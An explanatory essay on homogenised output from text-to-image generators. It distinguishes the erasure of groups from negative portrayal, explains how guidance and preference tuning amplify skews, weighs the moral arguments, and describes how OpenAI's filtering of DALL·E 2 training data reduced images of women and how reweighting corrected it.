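# When sameness in AI-generated images counts as bias: leaving groups out versus portraying them badly

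## What counts as bias in a set of generated images

A text-to-image generator turns a written request (the prompt) into a picture. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion brought such programs to a wide public in 2022, and designers, advertisers and office workers now routinely use their successors. When users repeatedly ask one of these programs for "a doctor" or "a happy person", the pictures often show much the same sort of person. Critics call this a bias. Others reply that nobody in the pictures looks bad, so it is hard to see whom they wrong. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly about the word "bias", which researchers use to mean several things.

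### What the generator has to fill in

The prompt "a doctor" is under-specified because it leaves out the person's gender, race and age. A written description can omit these details too, but a picture of a face has to show some skin tone and apparent age even when the prompt doesn't specify them.

In their April 2026 survey, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues describe how these models fill in details that the prompt leaves out. A text encoder converts the words into a long list of numbers. A second network starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture that fits those numbers. It usually works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end. No step is dedicated to gender or skin tone. Like the hairline and the lighting, they depend on what the model learned to associate with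 the word "doctor" and on the random noise it started from. If the encoder already associates "doctor" mostly with men, the range of people the model is likely to show narrows before any noise is removed.

An image generator starts each picture from new random noise, so running one prompt many times produces a sample from a distribution. A single picture of a doctor has to show someone, so we can conclude little if it shows a man, but a set of 200 pictures with 195 men is narrow. The output is homogenised when the people in such a set vary much less than the prompt allows.

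A generated figure has no identity, so counts of who appears in generated images rely on perceived attributes, such as "man" or "Black", that a viewer or classifier assigns. Perceived gender is fairly easy to label, but perceived race is much harder. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), two people labeled 648 web photographs by race or ethnicity, and their agreement score (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A count of skin tones or races in generated images should probably have wider error bars than a count of men and women.

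### Erasure, stereotyping and negative portrayal

The field's basic division of harms comes from *The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. It separates allocational harms, where a system unfairly withholds a loan or a job, from representational harms, which come from how a system depicts people. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) says representational harms occur when a system shows some groups in a less favourable light, demeans them, or "fails to recognize their existence altogether". This definition therefore covers leaving a group out as well as portraying it badly. Crawford's own 2017 list, reproduced in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021), also has separate entries for under-representation and stereotyping, as well as one for "ex-nomination", which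 means treating the dominant group as so ordinary that it needs no name.

Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language systems and found that many researchers never explained which behaviour harms whom, or why. They also objected to justifying concern about depiction by pointing to a hypothetical later harm, such as a lost job, because they consider a representational harm to be a harm in itself.

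Erasure in generated images is a group's absence or near-absence from pictures in which its members could fittingly appear, as when fifty pictures of "a doctor" include no women. Stereotyping is showing a group through fixed, over-general traits, roles or settings. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, cite earlier work in which generators equated disability with wheelchairs. Such pictures need not insult wheelchair users. Stereotypes can even flatter, and Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, count the "model minority" myth among them.

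A negative portrayal is an image that demeans, sexualises, criminalises or dehumanises the people it shows. Smith and colleagues mention a generator that drew people with dark skin for the prompt "a person stealing". That picture is also a stereotype, so the categories overlap. Erasure is different because a group can be missing from a set of images in which every doctor looks kind and competent.

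### Whether erasure is a harm of its own

*On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (Dev, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) sorts the harms of language systems into stereotyping, disparagement, dehumanisation, erasure and poor quality of service. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which covers programs that put descriptive tags on photographs, lists stereotyping, demeaning, erasing and "reifying", which means treating social groups as natural and fixed. Smith and colleagues' closest category to erasure is "representation bias", meaning output that favours some demographic groups over others. They list it separately from "stereotyping bias", which means linking groups to roles, traits or settings that the prompt did not mention.

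Erasure and stereotyping have separate labels nearly everywhere, but how they relate is more contested. Katzman and colleagues define erasure without reference to stereotypes. In their account, a tagging program that fails to apply the tag "person" to somebody in a hijab erases Muslims because the failure implies that Muslims do not merit recognition. Dev and colleagues see a "cyclical relation" in which stereotypes form when a group's variety goes missing, and stereotypes in turn push that variety out. Ghosh and colleagues, when presenting their findings, write that erasure results when stereotypes spread until little or no room remains for other aspects of an identity. They cite both of the other works for this, although neither makes erasure depend on stereotyping, and earlier in their paper they define erasure more simply as a lack of representation.

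If every picture generated for the doctor prompt shows a man, the result could be called a stereotype about who doctors are or an erasure of women who practise medicine. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a taxonomy covering algorithmic systems in general, classes a very similar case as stereotyping, in which language about women doctors treats "doctor" as if it excluded women. Dev and colleagues treat the parallel case of female surgeons as erasure. Katzman and colleagues make the general point that a measurement does not reveal which harm it measures. A count of men and women can be evidence of either harm, so the researcher has to state which one is meant.

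Erasure does not seem to be only a by-product of stereotyping. If it were, removing the stereotype would bring the missing group back, but Katzman and colleagues describe a case in which suppressing stereotypes may cause erasure. When a developer forces a tagging program to use the same mix of tags for Black and for white football players, the result may deny that race makes any difference to the players' lives, which is itself a form of erasure. Some prompts also have no obvious stereotype attached to them. If older people never appear in images of "a person waiting for a bus", a belief about who waits for buses is an implausible explanation.

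A definition borrowed from photo tagging needs adjusting before it applies to image generation. A tagging program that misses the menorah in a photograph has made a mistake, but no single picture is the correct response to the prompt "a doctor". In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) warn against such uncritical reuse. They consider Dev and colleagues' phrase "lack of adequate representation" too broad to show what a researcher must establish, and propose a definition with six components instead. They define erasure as the de-emphasis of a target in an object of analysis that ought to reflect certain base knowledge, compared with an alternative that does less to reproduce undesirable background conditions.

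Liu and colleagues wrote this for language systems, but it transfers fairly well. Take the fifty male doctors:

- The target is women who practise medicine.
- The object of analysis is the set of fifty pictures.
- The base knowledge is that many doctors are women.
- The background conditions are the long habit of picturing medicine as men's work.
- The alternative is a set in which women appear.
- The de-emphasis is their absence, measured against that alternative.

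If the prompt is "a Catholic cardinal", an all-male set of images does not count as biased, because the base knowledge contains no women cardinals to leave out.

It is hard to choose the alternative to compare a set of images with. Liu and colleagues found that researchers rarely state theirs, and for image generators there are several candidates for the target distribution, the mix of people against which to judge the output. Smith and colleagues report that some auditors ask for equal shares and others for shares that match workforce statistics. Dev and colleagues' standard doesn't quite match either. They argue that women may be a minority of surgeons in the United States, but they exist, so output free of erasure should keep showing them whatever their numbers. This standard requires coverage, which a set of images can provide even with very uneven shares.

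Smith and colleagues leave such choices out of their definition of "bias". They use the word for a measured skew and speak of "fairness" only once someone has named a target, so a finding of bias in their sense does not by itself show that anything is wrong. Dev and colleagues cite a common definition of bias, which they credit to Crawford, as a "skew that produces a type of harm". Ghosh and colleagues hold that bias is not always bad and does harm only when it embeds unjust stereotypes. Readers comparing audits should check which definition each one uses.

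### Two kinds of sameness

Homogenised output takes two easily confused forms. A set of images can leave a group out, or it can include the group but make its members look alike (within-group sameness). One set of fifty doctors might be all men, but vary in age, build and hair. Another might have twenty-five men and twenty-five women, with every woman about twenty-eight, slim and long-haired, with what might be the same face. An auditor who counts genders will flag the first set and pass the second, despite the sameness among its women.

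Corvi and colleagues define two terms that fit this distinction, although they developed them for text and do not apply them to images. Stereotyping, in their definition, implies that the members of a group resemble each other and differ from outsiders. Erasure implies resemblance across a whole social hierarchy, so that society looks simpler or more uniform than it is. Their example is a sentence denying that bisexuality is real, which reduces the range of sexualities to fewer groups than exist. An all-male set of doctors similarly makes the medical profession look more uniform than it is. The row of identical women is closer to stereotyping, because it implies that women resemble each other.

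Sameness within a group can also erase people, since a set in which every woman is twenty-eight has no older women. Dev and colleagues mean this when they mention missing "sub-populations". Researchers may call the result a stereotype of women or the erasure of older women, depending on which group they started from, and a careful audit would report both.

The two forms therefore need different measurements. Counting perceived attributes reveals a missing group, but detecting look-alikes requires a measure of how similar the images in a set are. Choosing that measure is a separate technical question.

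### How output becomes narrower than the data

The training data is an obvious possible source of bias, but until recently researchers could mostly only suspect it. Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in LAION-400M, a public collection of roughly 400 million captioned images from the web. Their software found about 200 million people large enough to classify. About 42% of the boxes around those people showed men and 35% showed women, with the rest mixed or unclear. Race or ethnicity was unclear in more than half of the boxes. White people were the largest identified group, at about 28% of all boxes, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group.

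The same dataset shows how being scarce differs from being portrayed badly. People whom the classifier labelled Middle Eastern appear in only a small fraction of the images, but their share of the images with crime-related words in the caption is about three times their share of the whole dataset. Adding more pictures of Middle Eastern people from the same sources would make them less scarce but might not weaken the association with crime.

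To see how far such patterns carry into the output, Girrbach and colleagues used two early versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each of 3,710 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner". They then compared the share of women in the images for each word with the share in LAION-400M photographs whose captions contained it. The generators had trained on parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, but Girrbach and colleagues expected its make-up to be similar. A linear relationship between the two shares accounted for about 64% of the variation between words. This is good evidence that the data determine which words skew towards men or women, but weaker evidence about how strongly they do so, because a generator could exaggerate every skew and still keep the words in the same order. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the relevant words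 with people who were not white.

Models do seem to exaggerate imbalances in their training data. LAION-400M is about 55% male when the mixed and unclear boxes are excluded, far less male than a page of identical men. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Seshadri and others in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, compared with 25% in the training data. That comparison somewhat overstates the exaggeration, because Seshadri and colleagues traced much of the gap to wording. Captions often state the person's gender, and the test prompts did not.

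A setting called guidance is a more specific culprit. At each denoising step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program pushes the result away from the empty-prompt prediction and towards the prompted one. The guidance scale, *w*, sets how hard it pushes; at *w* = 1 there is no extra push. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the idealised result as a distribution proportional to

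p(image) × p(prompt | image)^*w*

Images that fit the prompt well become more likely relative to images that fit it less well, and because *w* is an exponent, this advantage grows exponentially as *w* increases.

A simplified, hypothetical example shows how an exponent changes shares. If a generator without guidance would draw 70% men and 30% women for some prompt, cubing those shares gives 0.343 and 0.027, and rescaling them to add up to one gives a split of about 93:7. The output is now much narrower than what the model learned, even though the data have not changed and nobody has added a prejudice. The smallest groups shrink the most, proportionally. Shares of 60, 25, 10 and 5% become roughly 92.8, 6.7, 0.4 and 0.05%, so a group that made up one person in twenty now appears about once in 1,900 pictures and would seem absent to anyone looking at a page of results.

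Cubing corresponds to *w* = 3 in the formula if all images of one group fit the prompt equally well and the empty prompt yields the groups in equal numbers. Real generators satisfy neither assumption exactly, so 93:7 should not be read as a prediction for any product. The second assumption matters a good deal, because if the empty prompt also gave 70% men, the two skews would cancel and guidance would leave the split at 70:30. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed that amplification is smaller in practice when the prompted and empty-prompt outputs have similar skews. They used this finding to build a repair that shifts the empty prompt to suit each request.

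Kim and colleagues also split the total skew into two parts. Model bias is the distance between the target distribution and the output at a reference guidance scale, and guidance bias is what changing the scale adds. In the 70:30 illustration, with equal shares as the target, men are overrepresented by 20 percentage points at *w* = 1, and guidance adds nearly 23 more. In their tests of FLUX.2, a recent generator from Black Forest Labs, the skew grew as the scale rose. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had corrected for gender bias drifted from its target when the scale differed from the one used for the correction. A finding that a generator is balanced therefore applies to the guidance scale tested, which users can often change.

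Smith and colleagues instead attribute the sharpening to the training of the main network, which they think exaggerates skews because this helps it meet its training objective. Kim and colleagues assume that an unguided model follows its data, and they attribute the exaggeration to guidance. Their account seems better supported, because the standard training objective rewards a network for matching the data, and because they could increase or reduce the effect by changing the strength of the guidance. Smith and colleagues also suggest that compression contributes to within-group sameness. The compressed format keeps the features that dominate the training images but may discard finer detail, such as particular skin tones or facial structures, which the decoder cannot restore. They did not measure this effect, but it would explain why people from under-represented groups can come out with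 a generic face.

Tuning on human ratings can narrow the range of images further. Developers show people pairs of images, train a scoring model to predict which one they prefer, and adjust the generator to earn higher scores without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. The textbook version multiplies each image's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose, again as an illustration, that raters' tastes double the weight of pictures with male doctors. The 70:30 split becomes 140:30, or about 82:18. This can happen even if raters have no view about doctors, as long as they like a kind of lighting or pose that goes with pictures of men in the training data. A shared taste for young, smooth, symmetrical faces would make everybody look alike without changing the numbers of men and women. These effects are inferred from how the method works, and only tests before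 and after tuning could show how large they are in a given generator. Safety filtering of the training images and prompt revision, the automatic rewriting of a user's request, can also change who appears.

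## Why leaving a group out can be bias even when nobody is shown badly

The argument for calling erasure a bias has five premises:

1. A test for negative portrayal examines the people who appear in the images, so a group that never appears cannot fail it.
2. A set of images can be biased even if no single image in it is.
3. Given an under-specified prompt such as "a doctor", some widely used generators rarely or never show groups whose members could fittingly appear.
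4. People who see many such images come to regard the groups that appear as the ordinary case and everyone else as the exception.
5. It is unjust for people to count as exceptions in roles to which they have as much claim as anyone else.

If all five premises hold, a generator can do harm through pictures that contain nothing objectionable. The first two premises are conceptual, and a made-up example is enough to support them. The third and fourth are empirical. Audits can settle the third, but the fourth is about how viewers think, so testing it requires experiments on people. The fifth is a moral claim that no count of images could establish. A critic can therefore accept every audit and still reject the conclusion.

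### One hundred respectful doctors

Suppose a generator returns 100 pictures for the prompt "a doctor". All of them show men, and every man looks competent and kind. An auditor gives the set two scores. Portrayal is the share of pictures that demean nobody, which here is 100 out of 100, or 1. Variety is the chance that two pictures picked at random (putting the first back before picking the second) show people from different groups:

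variety = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Each *p* is one group's share of the set. The men's share is 1, so variety is 0.

Suppose a second generator returns 50 men and 50 women, but five of the pictures sexualise women. Its portrayal score is 0.95 and its variety score is 0.5, the highest possible with two groups. An auditor who checks only for negative portrayal will rank the all-male generator higher and miss that it draws no women.

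Any of the 100 pictures of men would fit in the rival's set, so whatever is wrong with the first set can't be a flaw in an individual picture. Similarly, a single six doesn't prove that a die is loaded, because the bias shows up only over many throws.

Even 100 pictures of men in a row can't show that a generator never draws women. A generator that draws women 5% of the time would produce such a run about once in 170 attempts, but one that draws them 1% of the time would do so more than a third of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the run rules out only shares of women above roughly 3%. The remaining doubt probably matters little, since a group that appears in one picture out of a hundred is nearly absent.

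The variety score also depends on which groups the auditor counts. If 50 pictures show Black men and 50 show white women, the set is evenly split by both gender and race but contains no Black women. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) proposes a measure that covers such combinations as well as single attributes. Its conclusion lists choosing a suitable reference distribution for each context as one of the remaining problems.

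Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* that tests for language models have a similar gap, because the standard ones look for something present in the text, such as a stereotype, a slur or a partisan leaning. They built a test for absence instead, putting 150 everyday questions about topics such as grief, marriage and honesty to 27 language models. An answer earned full marks if it mentioned any faith, any kind of clergy or any practice such as prayer, so it could fail only by leaving religion out.

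An image can include a group and still leave out something about it. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) discusses a slideshow of images from the generator Midjourney, in which a time traveller takes group selfies with people of the past. Nobody looks bad, but everyone, including Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors, has the same modern American smile. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) distinguishes this kind of omission, where a system gives a group the symbols of a dominant one, from the failure to show a group at all. It uses "erasure" only for the first, which is narrower than the usual sense. A test for bad portrayals can miss both kinds of omission.

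Bias can belong to a set of images, but sometimes a single image is enough to show it. Liu and colleagues found that researchers usually look for erasure as a pattern across many outputs, and encourage researchers to consider cases where one output is enough. For image generators, a reasonable candidate would be a single picture of "the staff of a large hospital" that shows forty people, all men.

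### When sameness is a fault

An image generator can have a variety score of zero without being biased. A hundred portraits of Marie Curie should all show the same woman, and a comic-book artist wants the hero's face to stay the same from panel to panel.

Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, turns this observation into a framework. It places a language model's outputs on a line from homogeneous to heterogeneous, and treats neither end as good in itself. The value of sameness depends on the aim of the task. Dhingra distinguishes four aims, each of which has a close counterpart in image generation:

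| Aim of the task | Dhingra's verdict | Label | A counterpart for images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | Variation is bad, because it means errors | Madness | A portrait of Marie Curie |
| Usefulness and novelty for the user | Variation is good, because it means creativity | Magic | Ten ideas for a poster |
| Fair representation | Sameness is bad, because it means erasure and stereotyping | Sin | "A doctor" |
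| Safety | Sameness is good, because it means reliable behaviour | Heaven | Refusing to draw a fake passport |

Creativity and fair representation both require variation, but of different kinds. A hundred images of male doctors, each in a different painting style, might delight a designer who is short of ideas, but they would still include no women. Dhingra therefore separates novelty for the user from coverage of demographic groups.

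The aims of safety and fairness can also conflict. Dhingra cites research suggesting that training language models to be safer can reduce the demographic and cultural range of what they write. A safety team could welcome this as consistency while a fairness team objects to it as erasure. Dhingra acknowledges that the framework offers no rule for choosing between them.

It also assumes that fair representation is one of the aims. A critic who thinks a picture of a doctor only has to be usable will classify the prompt under usefulness, where sameness is at worst dull. Dhingra's scheme helps locate this disagreement but cannot settle it. The reasons for caring about who appears come from older work in media studies and political philosophy.

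### Symbolic annihilation

In the 1970s, the communication researcher George Gerbner wrote of television drama that "absence means symbolic annihilation". In his view, appearing in the fictional world signifies social existence, so never showing a kind of person signifies that they don't exist socially. Wingate and colleagues trace the idea to a 1976 article by Gerbner and Larry Gross, although Gerbner had used the phrase by 1972. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman quotes the earlier version in *The Symbolic Annihilation of Women by the Mass Media* (1978) and applies it to women.

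The studies Tuchman gathered found that men made up 68% of the characters in prime-time drama in 1952 and 74% in 1973. Women were 51% of the American population and well over 40% of the workforce. Tuchman argued that television presents what a society values. Her example was the suburban family of the 1950s, with two parents and two children, which was the American ideal but not the most common household. She concluded that viewers learn from the scarcity of women that women don't matter much.

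Tuchman counted trivialisation and condemnation, as well as omission, as symbolic annihilation. Television trivialised women by showing them as childlike ornaments in need of protection, and it condemned working women by casting them as villains more often than it did housewives. The few working women on screen were also usually shown as incompetent or inferior to their male colleagues. Because her material combined omission with bad portrayal, it is hard to tell what omission does alone. The example of the hundred respectful doctors isolates omission better, but it is hypothetical.

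She also had stronger evidence about what television showed than about how it affected viewers. She cited psychologists' findings that children imitate what they watch, and thought it plausible that girls who saw mostly housewives would hope to become housewives. Rosalind Gill's essay *Gender*, written this century, remarks on the "extraordinary confidence" of the analyses from that period.

Applying the idea to image generators requires a further assumption. Tuchman compared the mass media to the medieval Catholic Church, which could send the same message to every class at once. A generator makes a new picture for each user, and hardly anyone except an auditor looks at a hundred pictures of doctors in a row. The skew can influence people only if they form an impression from pictures they see one at a time, in slides, leaflets and websites, without counting them. That seems possible, because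 all the pictures come from the same learned distribution. But viewers also see photographs and real doctors, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

### Recognition and equal standing

Even if viewers come to see women doctors as exceptions, we still need to explain why this is unjust. The best-known explanation is in the philosopher Charles Taylor's *The Politics of Recognition* (1992). It sets out the thesis that other people's recognition partly shapes a person's identity, so people can suffer real damage when their society shows them a confining or contemptible picture of themselves. The thesis covers nonrecognition, where others fail to acknowledge a person, as well as misrecognition, where they get the person wrong.

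Taylor argues that people work out who they are in dialogue with others, first with their parents and then with everyone who matters to them. In older, hierarchical societies, a person's rank largely fixed their identity, and recognition came with the rank. Modern people expect to have an identity of their own, which others may not acknowledge. In Taylor's account, recognition became a political demand once people could fail to get it.

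One of Taylor's examples resembles the problem of generated images. Campaigners wanted universities to widen a list of required authors made up almost entirely of "dead white males". Taylor reports their argument that the list gave women and students from excluded groups a demeaning picture of themselves, "either directly or by omission". Their complaint is about the list as a whole, so it could apply even if every book on it were excellent and none insulted anybody.

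This version of the argument depends on a psychological claim that will not be true of everyone. Many women doctors presumably keep their sense of themselves no matter how many stock pictures they see.

Engelmann and Susser build on another philosopher, Nancy Fraser, whose standard of "parity of participation" holds that justice requires social arrangements under which all adults can deal with one another as peers. For this, people need enough material resources and freedom from entrenched cultural norms that rank some kinds of people below others. Such norms can attribute too much difference to people or ignore what is distinctive about them. By this standard, a woman doctor has a complaint if patients keep taking her for a nurse, however secure she feels.

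Engelmann and Susser conclude that an inaccurate depiction is unjust when it helps keep some people below others in status, not merely because it is inaccurate. Following Fraser, they also hold that no metric can calculate parity of participation, so people have to debate it in public. An auditor can therefore use a variety score to spot a possible injustice, but not to prove one.

Fraser's standard seems the better foundation for the moral premise, because it concerns how people treat one another and does not depend on hurt feelings. But it also makes the argument harder to complete, since someone has to show that the pictures contribute to that treatment, and that depends on the uncertain premise about viewers.

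### "No picture is false and nobody is wronged"

A picture of a male doctor isn't false, because male doctors exist and showing one is consistent with women practising medicine too. No particular woman has grounds to complain that it should have shown her.

Corvi and colleagues have a reply to the point about truth, although they developed it for language systems. They draw on speech act theory, which studies what people do by speaking. "Can you pass the salt?" makes no claim about the world, but it can get someone to pass the salt. They hold that an output causes representational harm when it entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, which it can do without stating anything false.

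They also say that the entrenchment occurs when the system produces the output, and they treat changes in people's beliefs as additional effects. This seems hasty for images, because a picture that nobody opens entrenches nothing. If production alone caused the harm, there would be no need to study viewers.

Engelmann and Susser cite Safiya Noble's finding that image searches for doctors returned mostly men and searches for nurses mostly women. The results roughly matched who held those jobs in the United States at the time. Engelmann and Susser think the results arguably still reinforced an association that keeps women in lower-status work, though they grant there are reasonable arguments on the other side.

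The lack of an identifiable victim is less of a difficulty, because a practice can wrong the members of a group without singling any of them out. For example, nobody has a right to sit on a particular jury, but a court that never calls women wrongs women in general. That wrong is much greater than leaving a group out of stock pictures, because a seat on a jury carries power that a place in a picture does not.

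### "Users can ask for whomever they want"

One objection is that anyone who wants a picture of a woman doctor can type "a woman doctor". If the generator then produces one, the default has delayed that user by a second or two, so the objection is a good one as far as the user's own needs go.

Most people who see a generated doctor in a brochure had no say in the prompt. Suppose 100 designers each need a picture of a doctor for a brochure. Five ask for a woman, and the other 95 have no preference and type "a doctor". If the default is always a man, 95% of the brochures will show men, even though none of the designers wanted a man in particular. Defaults have the most influence when users have no preference, because those users have no reason to change the prompt.

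Asking also leaves women as the group that needs an adjective, while men need none, which is the pattern that Crawford called ex-nomination.

Explicit wording does not always work, either. For *Going PLACES* (2026), participants in the Global South tried to elicit harmful pictures from image generators, which is called red teaming. When they asked for everyday streets, homes and workplaces in their own regions, they got scenes of poverty and dirt. Some pictures showed poverty even when the prompt included signs of high social status, such as a request for a boy studying high-school physics in the Indian state of Jharkhand. Red teamers look for failures, so their results are evidence that explicit wording can fail, but not of how often it does.

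### "This stretches the word 'bias' too far"

If leaving anything out counts as bias, every set of pictures is biased. Two genders, six skin tones, five age bands and four body types combine in 240 ways, so a set of 100 portraits of one person each must omit at least 140 combinations. Treating omission as bias can lead to lists like the one in the *Taxonomy of the Biases of the Images created by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which includes the tendency of generators to leave out tattoos, piercings and other body modifications.

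The objection is weak as a complaint about usage, because statisticians have long called a sample biased when it misses part of the population. A telephone poll, for example, misses people without telephones, and nobody thinks the pollster has insulted them. The more serious worry is that "bias" also implies blame, so researchers who treat every gap as a bias will end up blaming developers for gaps that harm no one.

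Researchers therefore need some way to decide which gaps matter. Wingate and colleagues used a survey to decide this for text, where any answer also omits nearly everything. They asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect some religious content in answers to a pool of 343 questions, and kept the 150 questions on which the models' answers differed most from these expectations. In every category, the models mentioned religion less than people expected, but choosing the questions this way exaggerates the gap.

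People's expectations may also be a poor guide to whether images erase a group. People who grew up seeing only male doctors on screen may not expect to see anyone else, so an all-male set of images would pass a survey of their expectations.

Population figures are not obviously better. Liu and colleagues discuss a study of "geographic erasure" that measured how likely a language model is to complete "I am from" with each country's name, then compared the results with each country's share of the world's English speakers. They find it unclear why the model's probabilities should match those shares rather than, say, each country's share of the model's users.

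Corvi and colleagues' emphasis on social hierarchy suggests a narrower criterion, close to Engelmann and Susser's. Leaving a group out is serious when the group is defined by something like gender, race, age or disability, which affects people's power and opportunities but would not in a just world. People with tattoos face some prejudice, as the taxonomy points out, but it would be difficult to argue that showing only doctors without tattoos prevents tattooed people from living as equals. The argument is much stronger when the pictures leave out women.

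This criterion might miss harm to the group that is shown. If a hundred pictures of nurses all show women, the group left out is men, who are not subordinate in medicine. Engelmann and Susser were concerned that such pictures tie women to the lower-status job. Liu and colleagues make the related point that an omission can harm people other than those it omits. An auditor who finds a missing group should probably ask how the pattern affects the group that remains.

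### "Absence can be better than appearing"

Members of a group may prefer not to appear at all if the generator would show them badly, sometimes with good reason. Participants from Karnataka and Punjab in *Going PLACES* reported pictures of children at work when nothing in the prompt called for child labour. Including a group can also leave out some of its members. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023), a study of how three image generators depict people of different gender identities, notes that the people in pictures of non-binary individuals were almost always white.

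Including a group can also become tokenism. Taylor argues that praising a culture on demand, without having studied it, is condescending. He adds that such praise makes cultures more alike, because the speaker can judge them only by familiar standards. A developer who adds one woman to every batch of doctor images to satisfy an auditor is open to a similar complaint. Liu and colleagues cite Anna Lauren Hoffmann's warning that talk of inclusion can reduce the pressure for deeper challenges to injustice.

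These are good reasons to take care over how a group appears, but leaving the group out is still harmful, even if it is the lesser harm, and a group that a generator omits by default didn't choose to be left out. The dilemma is also fairly mild for the doctors, because a generator that can draw a hundred dignified men can presumably draw dignified women. Where it can't, the developer should fix how women are portrayed before increasing how often they appear.

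Letting people decide how they want to appear helps with some of this. *Stereotypes and Smut* bases its recommendations on what non-cisgender people want, following the disability activists' slogan "nothing about us without us". Engelmann and Susser support such consultation but doubt that it can resolve the problem, because developers choose whom to consult, members of a group disagree with each other, and an official picture of a group can pressure its members to conform.

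Unwanted visibility is the hardest part of the objection to answer. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) treats imposing identity categories on people without their consent as a separate harm. A generated figure has no identity to get wrong, but real people can suffer a similar harm when a developer decides what a Muslim or a non-binary person looks like.

Whether a set of similar images leaves a group out probably depends on whether a picture has to show the attribute. A portrait has to show some skin tone, so a hundred pale faces leave out people with darker skin. But any number of a hundred doctors might be gay, and a generator could make this obvious only by using stereotypes. An auditor would learn more about sexuality from prompts that make a relationship visible, such as "a married couple", by counting how many of the pictures show two women or two men.

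## DALL·E 2: filtering out sexual images also reduced the number of women

While preparing DALL·E 2 in 2022, OpenAI found that preventing bad portrayals could make a group appear less often. It removed graphic violence and sexual images from the training data to stop the generator from producing them, which might happen even with innocuous prompts. A model trained on the filtered data produced fewer images of women. OpenAI described the problem and a partial fix in a blog post that year.

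### What the filter removed

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. That was far too many for people to check, so the company trained classifiers to find the violent and sexual ones, starting from a few hundred examples of images that did and didn't belong in each category.

OpenAI improved these classifiers in two ways. To reduce false alarms, it had people label images that the current version had flagged, most of which turned out to be harmless. To find the bad images that the classifiers were missing, it took known examples they tended to get wrong, searched the whole collection for similar images, and had people label those too.

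OpenAI then had to decide how suspicious an image must look for the filter to remove it. It chose a strict setting that would catch nearly all the bad images but also remove many harmless ones, reasoning that it could always train a model on more data later but would struggle to remove what the model had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images didn't break OpenAI's rules.

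To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced more images of men than women, while the filtered copy produced almost exclusively images of men.

OpenAI suggested two causes. Women may appear in sexualised pictures more often than men, in which case even a perfectly accurate filter would remove more of them. The classifiers may also have been skewed, so that they flagged harmless pictures of women.

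The filters used only the images, but each image had a caption, so OpenAI could count words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

These figures seem too small to explain the CEO pictures. If the two words had initially been equally common, women's share would have fallen from 50% to about 48%. Even cubing the shares, as in the earlier illustration of guidance, would lower it only to 43%. The filter may have removed an unusually large share of the pictures relevant to CEOs, or OpenAI may have picked a striking example. It is hard to tell because OpenAI published no counts of the CEO images.

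### Reweighting the images that remained

To correct this, OpenAI made some of the remaining images count for more in training. In its example, the data starts with equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, say 100 of each. A filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, leaving 50 cats and 25 dogs. If each dog picture then counts double, the model learns as if it had seen 50 of each.

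OpenAI didn't want to pick by hand which groups to correct, so it trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. It used the guess to set each remaining image's weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The kinds of image that the filter disproportionately removed make up a larger share of the unfiltered data than of the filtered data, so the remaining images of those kinds get higher weights.

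This works only if the classifier is fairly crude. Every image that passes the filter is in both datasets, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give all those images the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI deliberately used a simple classifier that could recognise broad categories but could not confidently classify individual images.

The caption figures show how small the correction for women could be. Suppose that 1,000 captions contain "woman" and 1,000 contain "man", and that the classifier picks up only this difference:

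| | "Woman" | "Man" |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Images after filtering | 860 | 940 |
| Share after filtering | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Weight (50% divided by that share) | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Weighted count | 900 | 900 |

In the real data, reweighting reduced the change in both words to about 1% in either direction. OpenAI also trained the filtered copy of GLIDE further with the new weights. On the prompts where OpenAI had noticed bias, the results moved much closer to those of the unfiltered copy. Caption counts are only a proxy, as OpenAI acknowledged, because they miss every picture of a woman whose caption doesn't identify her as a woman.

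Reweighting aims to restore the balance of the unfiltered data, but the model trained on that data already generated mostly male CEOs. OpenAI left this larger problem out of the post, though in July 2022 it introduced a separate technique to make the people in DALL·E 2's images more diverse.

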